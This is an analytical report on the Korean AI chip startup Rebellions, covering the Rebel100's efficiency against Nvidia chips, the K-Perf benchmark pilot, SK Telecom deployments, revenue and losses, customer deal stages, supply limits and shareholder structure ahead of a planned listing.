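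In a November 2024 product brief, Rebellions (2024) promised the chip's current peak speed and memory capacity at 350 watts. The current page, Rebellions' *Rebel100™*, lists "up to 600W", which is 71 percent more. The brief also listed FP4, a 4-bit number format, while the current page lists only the 8-bit and 16-bit formats, FP8 and FP16. The chip may use less than its maximum most of the time. Rebellions says its eight-card server typically draws 4 kilowatts, which leaves at most 430 watts per card after subtracting 560 watts for the two ordinary processors. Still, efficiency is the company's main selling point, and the chip it built needs a lot more power than the one it announced. That gives buyers a reason to be cautious about its promises for the R200.

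### Comparison with Nvidia's chips

Tom's Hardware compared the Rebel100 with Nvidia's H200 and found similar peak performance, with the Rebel100 using 600 watts and the H200 using 700. But a customer buying in 2027 will choose between the Rebel100 and newer products. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, is already in data centres, and Nvidia planned to start shipping its successor, Rubin, in the second half of 2026. Wang (2026) reported in *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows* that Rebellions planned to start shipping the Rebel100 in the same half-year.

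The table uses the two companies' published specifications. A petaflop is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second.

| | Rebel100 | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 144 GB | 141 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 4.5 petaflops |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | None listed | None | 9 petaflops |
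| Maximum power | 600 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Bandwidth per watt | 8.0 GB/s | 6.9 GB/s | 8.0 GB/s |

Per watt, the Rebel100 can read memory slightly faster than the H200 and as fast as the B200. The B200 can do about a third more 8-bit arithmetic per watt and also supports 4-bit arithmetic. Rebellions does a little better when whole servers are compared. Its eight-card server draws at most 7 kilowatts, against about 14 for Nvidia's equivalent with eight B200s, so it has roughly a fifth more bandwidth per watt. That is respectable for a startup, but a much smaller advantage than its marketing suggests.

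Measured results favour the B200 more strongly. The software company Red Hat published MLPerf results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. Eight B200s produced 71,588 tokens per second under the test's limits on response time, and eight H200s produced 24,103. Per watt of maximum power, that is 8.9 tokens per second for the B200 and 4.3 for the H200. If the Rebel100 matched the H200's speed but drew 600 watts, it would produce 5.0, far less than the B200.

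Rebellions claims much better efficiency, at 3.2 times as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor, according to *Rebellions’ Rebel100 NPU*, a review by the industry analyst Jon Peddie. The H100 and H200 are about equally fast on gpt-oss-120b, so if the claim held on this model, the Rebel100 would reach nearly 14 tokens per second per watt and easily beat the B200. Only about half of the advantage can come from memory, since the Rebel100's bandwidth per watt is 1.7 times the H100's. The rest would have to come from using the hardware more fully, from drawing less than 600 watts in practice, or from a test that suited the chip. Peddie finds the design credible but adds that "independent benchmarks remain thin". The Rebel100's efficiency could therefore plausibly be anywhere from well below the B200's to well above it, and a buyer of the shares can't narrow that range using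 specifications.

### The K-Perf pilot

Korea's government has tried to fill this gap with K-Perf, a common test for Korean NPUs. Suppliers had been measuring their chips in different ways, which made it hard for customers to compare them. In December 2025 the science ministry announced a council of 15 companies and organisations to run the test. K-Perf measures the right things. Asia Business Daily's *2026 to Mark Korea's Rise as a Top 3 AI Powerhouse* (2025) lists them as the chip's throughput, the number of tokens it produces and the delay, for set models, number formats, and lengths of question and answer.

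The chip makers help run the test of their own chips. Asia Business Daily's *First Public Release of Domestic NPU Performance Indicator* (2025) lists Rebellions, FuriosaAI and HyperAccel on the council alongside customers such as Naver Cloud and KT Cloud. KT, the parent company of KT Cloud, also owns shares in Rebellions. Nvidia also belongs to the consortium behind MLPerf, so this is not a scandal, but it makes publishing the full results important, because outsiders can then find any test conditions that happen to favour a member.

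The science ministry ran a pilot evaluation with two public bodies, the Telecommunications Technology Association and the Institute for Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation. 박 reported on 7 June that FuriosaAI had shown that its performance scales across several cards, while Rebellions had run a very large language model on a single chip with high performance. Kim reported in July that the model was gpt-oss-120b and that it ran on a Rebel100 card using BF16, a 16-bit number format.

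Rebellions can run gpt-oss-120b on one Rebel100 card because it chose to buy enough memory for the card, which has 144 GB. FuriosaAI's *Serving gpt-oss-120b at 5.8 ms TPOT with two RNGD cards* says that the model needs at least 60 GB, so FuriosaAI has to use two of its 48 GB cards. OpenAI designed the model to fit on a single 80 GB GPU, so running it on one card gives Rebellions no advantage over Nvidia.

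In BF16, which uses 16 bits per weight, the model's 120 billion weights would take up 240 GB, far more than the card holds. OpenAI released most of the weights in a 4-bit format, so the card presumably stored them that way and converted them to BF16 for the arithmetic. This preserves accuracy and keeps memory traffic low, but a chip with 4-bit arithmetic can skip the conversion and do more multiplications in the same time.

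The pilot was a success for Rebellions, since public bodies watched its new chip run a demanding model. But Kim's account of it doesn't give the speed, response time or power draw, or compare the chip with one from Nvidia, so nobody can work out a saving from it. FuriosaAI's own demonstration, which was separate from K-Perf, is more useful in this respect. Its two cards took 5.8 milliseconds per token for one user, or about 172 tokens per second. Rebellions could publish the same measurement for the same model on one card.

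### Running SK Telecom's 500-billion-parameter model

On 23 July 2026, Rebellions announced that it had run SK Telecom's A.X K1 model on one of its servers. Telecompaper's *SKT releases 688 Bn-parameter AI model for industrial and consumer use* reports that A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, which are, for practical purposes, the model's weights. The two companies had adapted the model and the chip's software to each other, so this was a demonstration by Rebellions and a customer that owns part of Rebellions.

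The server holds eight Rebel100 cards with 1,152 GB of memory in total. At 8 bits per weight, A.X K1 takes up 519 GB, which leaves plenty of room for users' caches. At 16 bits it would take up 1,038 GB and leave very little, so Rebellions probably used 8 bits or fewer.

A.X K1 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts, called experts, only a few of which work on each token. *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨"* (안, 2026) reports that SK Telecom's models use 33 billion weights per token. For one user at 8 bits, the server therefore reads only 33 GB per token, less than half as much as for the 70-billion-weight model above. Serving many users at once is harder because their tokens need different experts. A large batch makes the server read most of the 519 GB in every round, and the cards have to send tokens back and forth over their relatively slow links.

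Rebellions did test several users at once. It demonstrated a map service that answered questions such as which pharmacies open at the weekend, and Rebellions (2026) says the service handled simultaneous requests "without bottlenecks". The company also claims "infrastructure capability on par with global high-performance GPU servers", but it doesn't name the GPU server or give the number of users, tokens per second, response time, electricity use or number format. Readers can't check the claim of parity without these details.

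*Rebellion Successfully Runs SKT’s 500B AI Model Using Domestically Developed NPU* (Kim, 2026) describes the run as the first time a single server had processed a model of more than 500 billion parameters. This can only be true of Korean NPUs, since operators had been running DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models on single servers with eight Nvidia GPUs since 2025. SK Telecom's next model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters and runs on eight Nvidia B200s. A compressed version needs only four (서, 2026, *SKT, 'A.X K2' 경량화 모델 무료 배포…"AI 생태계 활성화 기여 목적"*).

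The demonstration shows that eight Rebel100 cards can work together on a model too big for any one of them, and that the software can handle mixtures of experts, now the standard design for large models. This settles one doubt about the chip, since a chip startup can easily fail at this stage.

### Live services and public trials

Rebellions has better evidence of reliability than of efficiency. SK Telecom uses Rebellions' chips in four live services, including call summaries and the detection of fraudulent text messages. They process about 14 million tasks and more than 4 billion tokens a day, according to *리벨리온 AI칩, SKT 서비스 4곳에 확대…하루 1400만건 처리* (권, 2026). SK Telecom started in December 2025 with the Atom Max, an older chip, so this record is better evidence of the quality of Rebellions' software and support than of the Rebel100's.

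Four billion tokens a day averages about 46,000 per second. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*, a page of measurements from a chip research firm, gives 44,489 per second for a single B200 running that model. The comparison is rough because SK Telecom's models are different, its traffic has peaks that require spare capacity, and SemiAnalysis probably counts the tokens in users' questions as well as in the answers. Even so, the four services together are a small workload by the standards of modern AI data centres.

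Two public trials could provide the missing comparison. *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도* (한, 2026) describes a government plan to run civil servants' AI tools on Korean NPUs and compare their performance and cost with those of the GPUs it already uses. In October the science ministry announced the first use of K-Perf to check a real purchase of Rebellions' chips, at a Korea Electric Power Corporation substation. That trial will cover on-site performance and savings, according to Edaily's *한전 변전소에 리벨리온 NPU…‘K-Perf’ 첫 실전 검증* (2026). Because the government owns shares in Rebellions, it should publish the raw measurements along with its verdict.

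### Tokens per second, per dollar, per watt

Park's measure divides tokens per second by both price and power, which is mathematically flawed if taken literally. Eight identical chips produce eight times the tokens per second at eight times the price and power, so together they score an eighth of what one chip does, although each chip is just as good. The measure therefore gives smaller chips higher scores even when they are no more efficient. It's better to calculate tokens per dollar and tokens per watt separately.

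Cost usually matters more than power efficiency. SemiAnalysis' cost estimates imply that an H200 costs about $1.21 an hour to own and run. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, using 600 watts instead of 700 saves one cent an hour before cooling, which a buyer would hardly notice. Power matters far more to a data centre that can't get a bigger electricity connection, because tokens per watt then determine how much it can sell.

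Both ratios also depend on how quickly users want their answers. In SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — H200 vs MI355X*, an H200 produces a total of 6,714 tokens per second when each user receives 92 per second. When each user receives 147, the batch has to be smaller and the total falls to 4,482. The table compares these measurements with a hypothetical NPU that costs $1.00 an hour and draws 600 watts. Its speeds are invented to show the effect and are not estimates for the Rebel100.

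| | H200 | Imaginary NPU |
|---|---|---|
| **92 tokens per second for each user** | | |
| Total tokens per second | 6,714 | 6,000 |
| Tokens per second per watt | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.050 | $0.046 |
| **147 tokens per second for each user** | | |
| Total tokens per second | 4,482 | 3,000 |
| Tokens per second per watt | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.076 | $0.093 |
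| **92 tokens per second, with the H200 busy 80% of the time and the NPU 50%** | | |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.063 | $0.093 |

The NPU costs less and uses less electricity than the GPU at the slower speed, but it does worse on both at the faster speed. If it sits idle half the time, it costs more even at the slower speed, because the owner has paid for it whether it runs or not. Low utilisation is a real danger for a specialised chip because its owner has fewer options when demand drops at night, while a GPU's owner can switch to training or another model.

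Real chips show a smaller version of the same effect. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's GB200 system produced 104 percent more tokens per chip than AMD's MI355X when each user received 127 tokens per second, and 149 percent more at 187. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — H100 vs MI300X* shows that Nvidia's H100 was 1 percent cheaper per token than AMD's MI300X at 89 tokens per second, while the MI300X was very slightly cheaper at 142.

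A supplier can choose the speed, the rival and the power figure that make its product look best, so a single ratio means little without its conditions. FuriosaAI claims 1.66 times as many tokens per kilowatt as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, on a named model, with long questions and 37 tokens per second for each user. It also states enough for readers to check the claim. It assumes 3.0 kilowatts for its own server and 6.5 for Nvidia's, which means the Nvidia server produces about 30 percent more tokens in total. The comparison is also with one of Nvidia's cheaper cards rather than a B200. Rebellions should publish at least this much about the Rebel100, together with a price, before it asks the public to value the company on its efficiency.

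### The software a buyer needs

A customer can't use a chip's speed without software that supports it. Developers usually write models in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit. A compiler then translates each model for the chip, decides where to keep the weights and arranges for data to arrive just before the cores need it. The customer also needs serving software, such as the popular open-source program vLLM, to collect requests from users, group them into batches and manage their caches. Rebellions says that the Rebel100 works with both PyTorch and vLLM, so in principle a customer can keep its existing programs and change only the hardware.

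Better software can improve performance as much as a better chip can. According to a note in Red Hat's MLPerf table, the performance of a system with eight AMD chips improved by 20 percent on the same hardware after the results were submitted. FuriosaAI's 5.8 milliseconds per token came from work on its compiler, including an automatic search for better ways to arrange data in memory. Rebellions' Rebel100 may also get faster after customers install it, but so will Nvidia's chips, and far more programmers work on those.

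New models are the hardest part. Rebellions advertises support for more than 300 models, including the gpt-oss, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, but that number doesn't show how fast each one runs or how long customers wait for support for a new one. SK Telecom's A.X K2, for example, came out in the same summer as the A.X K1 demonstration and uses a new way of consulting earlier text. SK Telecom says it processes 67.7 percent more tokens than A.X K1 with inputs of 120,000 tokens. Rebellions has to write efficient code for this method before its customers can benefit, and it will have to do the same for each new design that becomes popular.

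At a parliamentary forum in September, Park argued that public buyers should stop writing their requirements around foreign GPUs and compare accelerators by measured performance. Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association replied, in effect, that performance is not enough. Memory chips follow standards, so a good one will sell, but he called AI "an ecosystem business" in which chips, software and models have to come together. 권 (2026), in *"엔비디아 독주 뚫으려면 국내서 먼저 써야"…K-팹리스, NPU 수출 지원 호소*, reported both views. They are compatible, because a fair comparison of measured performance would include the software, and a supplier with a weak compiler would lose.

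This seems to best explain why Rebellions bought SqueezeBits. Much of the work of compressing a model is quantisation, which means storing weights with fewer bits. By the formula above, going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the maximum speed for a single user, and it also frees up memory for more users. Engineers need skill to choose which weights can lose precision without spoiling the answers. A chip company that does this itself can offer customers a tested, compressed model on the day they install the server.

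Compressing weights to 4 bits will help the Rebel100 less than a B200 if the Rebel100 has no 4-bit arithmetic. It could still store weights at 4 bits and read them faster, but it would have to expand them before multiplying, so compression would do little for prefill or very large batches. SK Telecom has already released a version of A.X K2 in NVFP4, a 4-bit format Nvidia designed for its own chips, which halves the number of B200s the model needs. If SqueezeBits' engineers can get A.X K2 running on a single Rebellions server at a similar cost per token, they will have justified the purchase.

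## Checking who pays for the chips

Rebellions tripled its revenue in 2025, and SK Telecom, its largest known customer, has installed its first servers with the Rebel100. But most of Rebellions' known customers either own shares in the company or belong to a government that does, so their purchases are weaker evidence of future sales than the same purchases by outsiders would be.

### Revenue and losses

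Rebellions' audited accounts are on DART, the Financial Supervisory Service's public disclosure website. NewsTomato's *SK텔레콤, AI 반도체 승부수에 지분법 손실 2.6배* (2026) took these figures from it:

| Billion won | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.3 | 32.0 |
| Research and development | 81.7 | 119.8 |
| Operating loss | 87.2 | 120.5 |
| Loss on investors' conversion rights | 19.6 | 69.9 |

For comparison, 박 gives 2025 revenue of 5.7 billion won for FuriosaAI and 3.3 billion for DEEPX. Some of Rebellions' growth since 2024 may come from that year's merger with Sapeon, so the tripling probably slightly overstates how much the business itself grew.

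Research and development cost almost exactly as much as the company lost on its operations. All its other costs were about 32.7 billion won, roughly the same as its revenue. In 2024 they were 15.8 billion won, one and a half times revenue. This fall relative to revenue is encouraging, although it depends on which costs Rebellions classes as research. The company could get close to breaking even by cutting research, but then it would have no next chip to sell.

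Rebellions would need far more customers to pay for that research out of sales. It hasn't published a price, but suppose, for illustration, that it sold each eight-card server for 400 million won and kept half of that after paying its suppliers. It would then have to sell about 600 servers a year to cover what it spent on research in 2025.

Rebellions isn't about to run out of money. The 640 billion won it raised in March would cover more than five years of operating losses at the 2025 rate. But an operating loss is only a rough guide to how much cash a chip company uses. Rebellions has to pay for manufacturing and memory before its customers pay, and in the example above, a year of servers would cost 120 billion won to make. It has also bought SqueezeBits and has to develop the R200. Readers of the registration statement should look at the cash flow statement, especially how much cash is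 tied up in unsold chips and bills customers haven't paid.

Little information is available for 2026. In July, Park said Rebellions had begun to earn real revenue, according to TMTPost's *三星电子支持的韩国AI芯片创企Rebellions计划明年在韩IPO*, but he gave no figure. A company representative told NewsTomato in June that it was hard to predict when Rebellions would make a profit.

SK Telecom owns enough of Rebellions that it must include a share of the company's losses in its own results. That share was 16.4 billion won in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6.3 billion a year earlier. Unless SK Telecom's stake grew in between, Rebellions' total loss must have risen by a similar factor or more, though some of the increase may be paper losses.

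### How a higher valuation makes the loss bigger

Rebellions' net loss for 2025 was 206.9 billion won, 86.4 billion more than its operating loss. Most of the difference is a paper loss that accounting rules require a startup to record on its convertible shares when it becomes more valuable.

Rebellions became subject to this rule when it switched to the Korean version of the international accounting standards while preparing to list. Suppose a fund pays 10 billion won for preferred shares that it can exchange for 1 percent of the company's ordinary shares. If the company's value later doubles, that 1 percent might be worth 20 billion won. The right to get it for the original price might then be worth 9 billion won more than before, so the company would record an extra 9 billion won of debt and an equal loss.

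This paper loss accounts for 69.9 billion won of Rebellions' net loss in 2025. Without it, the net loss would have been 137 billion won. The 2026 accounts could easily include another large paper loss, because investors valued the company at 3.4 trillion won in March 2026, after the 2025 financial year had ended.

When the holders convert, normally at or before a listing, the debt becomes part of shareholders' equity. No cash leaves the company at that point either. Cash would leave only if the investors demanded their money back, for instance because the listing had failed. If Rebellions' value fell, the company would instead record a gain, making a bad year look better than it was. The operating loss is the safer figure to follow whether its value rises or falls.

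### How firm each deal is

Chip startups announce many kinds of deal, and the headlines tend to make them sound alike. They can be ranked by how much the customer has committed:

1. **Memorandum.** A statement of intent, like the November agreement with Nvidia.
2. **Trial.** The customer spends its engineers' time on the chip, though the supplier may lend the hardware for free.
3. **Signed order.** The customer has agreed to a quantity and a price. The order is only as firm as its cancellation terms.
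4. **Delivery.** The customer has the chips, and the supplier can normally record revenue once the customer accepts them.
5. **Repeat order.** The customer has used the chips and pays for more.

A repeat order is the best evidence because the buyer already knows what the chip costs to run and how often it fails. The table shows how far each of Rebellions' known or reported customers had got by early December 2026.

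| Customer | Stage reached | Tie to Rebellions |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, Atom Max | In commercial use, since extended to more services | Second-largest shareholder |
| SK Telecom, Rebel100 | Delivery of 40 servers | Second-largest shareholder |
| SK Telecom and Nvidia, R200 | Memorandum | SK Telecom as above |
| Korea Electric Power Corporation | Purchase, with performance checks | State-controlled |
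| Public CCTV systems | Installed, size undisclosed | Public sector |
| KB Financial | Cooperation agreement | KB Securities is an investor and underwriter |
| KT | No published Rebel100 order | Shareholder |
| Saudi Aramco | Supply planned for 2027 | Its venture fund is an investor |
| Data centre in Tokyo | Reported plan for over 100 racks | None known |
| Callosum | Reported partnership | None known |

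### SK Telecom's order

In August, SK Telecom and Rebellions were still discussing how many Rebel100s SK Telecom would take in October. An industry source said SK Telecom had a limited budget and could not settle the quantity until the two companies agreed on a price (전, 2026, *리벨리온, SK텔레콤에 K-NPU '리벨' 칩 공급..."물량은 미정*). People in the industry expected a large order. But if the budget is fixed, a lower price gets SK Telecom more chips and brings Rebellions no more money, so the number of chips is a poor guide to revenue.

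SK Telecom has since installed 40 servers with eight Rebel100 cards each, or 320 cards in total, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom deploys 40 servers powered by South Korean AI chips*. The order can't have brought in very much. Each server would have to cost 800 million won, or about $68,000 per card, for the order to match Rebellions' 2025 revenue. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running an Nvidia H200 costs $1.21 an hour, or about $53,000 over five years, and SK Telecom would be unlikely to pay more than that for a chip of similar speed. At the 400 million won per server assumed above, the order would be worth 16 billion won, half of 2025 revenue. The 40 servers are also less than a tenth of the 600 a year in the earlier example.

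The order is also small by Korean standards. Nvidia has agreed to supply Korea with 260,000 GPUs, about 800 for each Rebel100 card SK Telecom has installed. A journalist mentioned the 260,000 figure in a question at the November event where the companies signed their memorandum, as 안, 박 and 권 (2026) reported in *SKT "한국서 가장 싼 AI 토큰 생산"…리벨리온 "토큰 수출국 목표" [일문일답]*.

SK Telecom has good reasons to start small. 전 reports that the company had put the older Atom Max into service without proper testing, partly because of a reorganisation, and ran into difficulties. This time a dedicated team was to test the chips on arrival, and SK Telecom would gradually introduce them into commercial services in 2027. The tests had slipped from July because Rebellions raised the chip's specifications and then needed longer than expected to tune its servers. The same source said the chip had exceeded SK Telecom's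 expectations and that staff were keen to use it.

The trouble with the Atom Max makes SK Telecom's later use of it more convincing evidence of real demand. 권 reports that SK Telecom began using the chip in more services in June 2026. It now shares a pool of the chips among several services and keeps GPUs for the work that needs them. SK Telecom part-owns Rebellions, but if it had only wanted to please the startup, it could have left the chips in one minor service.

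Even so, SK Telecom has a financial interest in Rebellions' success that an ordinary customer wouldn't. It values its stake at 347.2 billion won more than its share of Rebellions' net assets, mostly because of what it expects the company to become. If Rebellions disappoints, SK Telecom may have to write off some of that amount and report a loss. A 16 billion won order that helps the listing succeed could therefore pay for itself even if the chips were mediocre. There's no evidence that SK Telecom bought them for this reason, and its plan to test them thoroughly suggests it means to use them. But an outsider can't tell from the order alone which motive led to it.

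If the contract lets SK Telecom finish testing before it accepts the servers, Rebellions may have to record some of the revenue in 2027, which would affect the accounts that share buyers see. Rebel100 sales for 2026 could then look weak because testing was slow. Even if they are strong, most of them could come from this one delivery.

SK Telecom could also become more important to Rebellions. It plans to sell tokens from the combined Nvidia and Rebellions system to companies and public bodies over the internet. Its chief technology officer, Jung Suk-geun, argued that having to buy NPUs and build their own data centres would be a very high barrier for ordinary customers, according to 안 and colleagues. He is probably right, and the plan could bring the chips to many more users. But those users would pay SK Telecom, so Rebellions' accounts would still show one customer. To judge whether SK Telecom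 will order more chips, investors would need to know how busy its servers are.

### The state and the banks

Park told Gordon that the government wanted one champion and asked SK Telecom and KT, which he called the country's top two data centre companies, to "please become Rebellions' customers". A government request gets a startup a meeting and perhaps a trial, but a telecoms company can comply with a token purchase. A forecast shouldn't include an order from KT until KT announces one and gives its size.

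Public bodies themselves have bought on a modest scale. According to a headline listed with 전's report on the underwriters, Rebellions announced in August what it called the first conversion of public CCTV systems to a Korean NPU. Video analysis suits a specialised chip because the same model runs all day on a steady stream of pictures, so the hardware is rarely idle. The conversion is weak evidence of demand for the Rebel100, whose large memory is meant for language models. The purchase at Korea Electric Power's substation is useful mainly for the measurements it should produce.

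Some of SK Telecom's demand may also come from the state. Telecompaper reports that the 40 servers will support parts of a service called "Everyone's AI", along with internal tools for accounting and security. The service is probably linked to the government's "AI for All" programme, which Gordon describes as a plan to give Koreans free local chatbots. If so, a change in the programme's budget could affect how many more servers SK Telecom needs.

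KB Financial could be a valuable customer because banks have strict security requirements and a lot of routine text to process. But KB has ties to Rebellions, so a paid order from a bank outside the KB group would be much better evidence that Korean financial firms want the chips.

Rebellions is trying to reach such buyers through partners. In August it agreed with Liner, a Korean startup that makes AI agents, to sell software and chips as a package, as 박 reported. In October it invested in CCK Solution, which makes AI software for accounting and finance. Edaily's *CCK솔루션, 리벨리온 투자 유치…‘국산 AI 풀스택’으로 금융·공공 공략* (2026) describes a plan to sell CCK's software with Rebellions' NPUs to financial companies and public bodies.

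This is a sensible way to sell to customers who want a working product and don't care about the chip inside it, but it creates a new risk that the accounts will mislead readers. If Rebellions puts money into a partner and the partner spends it on Rebellions' chips, revenue rises without any outside money coming in. Nothing suggests that CCK has done this. The notes on related parties should show how much each partner bought, and investors should subtract from revenue any purchases that Rebellions funded.

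### Customers abroad

Rebellions' newer plans abroad are larger than the Atom installations it already has there, but less certain. They include supplying Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, in 2027, filling more than 100 server racks at a data centre in Tokyo, and a partnership with the British company Callosum. These remain plans until there is a published contract or a delivery.

Aramco isn't fully independent either, because its venture capital fund, Wa'ed Ventures, invested in Rebellions in 2024. The Tokyo project would matter most, because it would be large and its buyer would have no obvious reason to support a Korean national champion. With just two servers in each rack, its 100 racks would hold 200 servers, five times as many as SK Telecom has installed. If Rebellions includes this project in its sales forecast, the registration statement should disclose which chip the racks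 will use, who pays, and whether the customer can cancel.

### Whether sales at home lead to sales abroad

The company and its partners argue that Korean customers have to come first. Operators don't want to put an untested chip into a service that people depend on, so a startup needs a first customer willing to try it. At the November event, Jung said that Korean companies should prove the chips in real data centres at home and use that record to expand abroad. Park said that Rebellions had spent a long time on trials with SK Telecom and the science ministry and now had to work out how to scale up.

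This is a reasonable strategy. A foreign telecoms company with similar services could learn a lot from SK Telecom's experience. Governments worried about depending on American or Chinese suppliers may also see Korea as a safer source of chips.

But foreign buyers will know that SK Telecom is a shareholder and that the government asked it to buy, so they will discount its endorsement. They need SK Telecom's data on cost, speed and failures. Sovereign AI could also hurt Rebellions abroad, because a country that wants to stop depending on foreign chips might prefer to support its own designers.

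안 and colleagues report that Park also wants to make Korea a "token exporter". The chips would stay in Korean data centres, and foreigners would pay for the models' answers. This could create demand for Rebellions' chips without the company building a sales force in every country. However, SK Telecom or another Korean operator would collect the export revenue and bargain over the price of the chips, so successful token exports wouldn't make Rebellions less dependent on that operator.

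Related customers can supply a startup's first sales, but there are only a few of them and they will eventually have the chips they need, so most of the growth in any forecast has to come from outsiders. A company that is listing must disclose its revenue by region and how much comes from each customer that accounts for 10 percent or more, though it doesn't have to name them. Investors can combine this with the note on related parties to work out how much revenue came from customers with no stake in the company. Growth in that amount would support Rebellions' argument about references.

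### What could hold up deliveries

Rebellions' finance chief complained of a chip shortage. A month later, the reported obstacles to the company's largest order were price and SK Telecom's budget. Both accounts can be true, since the shortage may have kept the price high. But at least for this customer, a larger supply of chips wouldn't by itself have led to a larger order.

Rebellions currently needs very little of Samsung's capacity. A standard 300-millimetre silicon wafer has room for about 180 of the Rebel100's dies. If 70 percent of them work, one wafer yields enough for about 32 chips, so SK Telecom's 320 cards would have taken about 10 wafers. Even 600 servers would take about 150 wafers, while a large chip factory processes tens of thousands a month.

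Samsung also has to package each chip, and a fault at that stage can waste all four dies and their memory. A small customer may have to wait behind larger ones for a place on the production line. Rebellions can't easily switch manufacturers, because it designed the dies for Samsung's process and would have to redo much of that work.

High-bandwidth memory is likely to be the tighter limit. Rebellions would need 19,200 stacks for 600 servers. The 260,000 GPUs that Nvidia is to supply to Korea would need about 2 million stacks if each used eight, as the B200 does. Rebellions would need less than 1 percent of the memory required for Nvidia's sales to this one country. A supplier could provide that amount without much trouble, but it has little commercial reason to put Rebellions first or offer it a good price.

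Jung said in August that server memory was hard to secure anywhere in the world, as 서 (2026) reported in *SKT "AI 경쟁은 인프라 경쟁..2~3년이 골든타임*. He was speaking about data centres in general and promoting SK Telecom's plans to build them. Still, a shortage would affect Rebellions twice, since its servers also need ordinary memory for their main processors.

Park says the government asked Samsung and SK hynix, both shareholders, to help Rebellions. That makes them less likely to stop supplying it with memory, but it doesn't oblige them to sell cheaply. If memory prices rise, Rebellions must charge more for a chip whose selling point is its low cost or accept a smaller profit on each one.

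To secure supply for 2027, Rebellions probably has to commit to buying wafers and memory months before its customers have signed. If the orders don't come, it will be left with chips that lose value as Nvidia releases new ones. The registration statement should list these purchase commitments next to signed orders. If signed orders exceed the chips on hand and in production, supply really is the problem. A growing stock of finished Rebel100s would point to weak demand.

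## Checking who owns the company and what they want

Investors put 640 billion won, about $400 million, into Rebellions in March 2026, which allows the company to order wafers and memory before its customers sign. They joined many other owners, including the company's manufacturer, its largest known customer and the Korean state. Some owners want to sell at a profit after the listing, while others may hold their shares for years because they want Korea to have its own chip supplier or want Rebellions as a business partner.

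### The March 2026 round

The state and private investors contributed nearly equal amounts. According to 전, the National Growth Fund invested 250 billion won and the state-owned Korea Development Bank 50 billion. Mirae Asset, a Korean financial group, led a further 300 billion won of investment, though it may not have provided all of that itself. It was the anchor investor, one whose early commitment encourages others to join. The remaining 40 billion won presumably came from existing shareholders exercising their rights to buy new shares.

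The National Growth Fund is a five-year, 150 trillion won programme. The government has set aside 15 trillion won of this to buy shares in innovative companies, and Rebellions was the first company it chose. Unlike a subsidy, the shares earn the state a profit if Rebellions does well, but taxpayers can lose the whole investment if it fails.

Rebellions said the round brought its value to 3.4 trillion won, which suggests that the figure includes the new money. In that case, the March investors bought 18.8 percent of the company (640 billion won out of 3.4 trillion), and the National Growth Fund owns 7.4 percent. If the company was worth 3.4 trillion won before the investment, the fund owns about 6.2 percent.

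Rebellions said it would use the money it raised in March to speed up hiring. It had about 300 employees that month, and Park wanted to more than double that. Even if 300 new employees each cost 150 million won a year, the total would be 45 billion won a year, or 7 percent of the money raised, so most of the rest is available for making chips, developing the R200 and buying other companies. The registration statement should show how much Rebellions has spent on each, because if it still has most of the March money, it needs a good reason to ask the public for more.

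### Who holds the shares

No single person or company owns most of Rebellions. At the end of 2024, Park owned about 9.36 percent and Oh, the chief technology officer, about 9.72 percent, according to merger filings that 전 reported on in August. Their stakes have since shrunk because the company has issued new shares to other investors. The March round alone would have cut them to about 7.6 and 7.9 percent, and Samsung's investment in 2025 will have cut them further.

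The SK companies got their shares through the merger with Sapeon. Rebellions (2024) announced that the two sides had valued Rebellions at 2.4 times Sapeon's value, so Sapeon's owners were due 29.4 percent (1/3.4) of the combined company. SK Telecom and Rebellions said in their joint Korean announcement that SK Telecom, SK hynix and SK Square, the group's investment company, would first sell shares equal to 3 percent of the merged company. That left the three SK companies with at most 26.4 percent in total.

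That sale was meant to make Rebellions' managers the largest shareholder. The English announcement wrongly calls them "majority shareholders", but the two founders, Park and Oh, together held only about 19 percent. Whether they were even the largest depends on whether the three SK companies are counted separately or together. SK Telecom was probably the second-largest shareholder, in which case the founders held more than it did, but they may have held less than the three SK companies combined.

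The table shows estimates of the main holdings after the March round and then after an IPO in which new shares make up 10 percent of the company. The estimates exclude the 2025 investment, whose dilution is unknown, and assume the founders and SK companies have not bought or sold shares since the merger.

| Owner | After March 2026 | After the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Oh | At most 15.5% | At most 13.9% |
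| SK Telecom, SK hynix and SK Square | At most 21.4% | At most 19.3% |
| National Growth Fund and Korea Development Bank, from the March round only | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Mirae Asset and the investors it led | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Everyone else | At least 45% | At least 41% |
| Buyers in the IPO | None | 10% |

"Everyone else" includes Samsung, KT, the chip designer Arm, Kakao Ventures, Aramco's venture fund, KB Securities and Pavilion Capital, which belongs to Singapore's state investor Temasek. Rebellions has dozens of shareholders, and the registration statement will have to list the large ones. The most useful column in that list will be the one that assumes all preferred shares have become ordinary shares.

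SK Telecom has little need to sell soon. It had about 1.7 trillion won of cash and short-term deposits at the end of March 2026, and one of its representatives told NewsTomato that it had not invested for a short-term gain. The representative also said SK Telecom did not need to write down its stake, because Rebellions' valuation was high and investors expected it to grow. Once the shares trade, investors will reassess that valuation every day, so SK Telecom has a reason to want a high share price even if it never sells.

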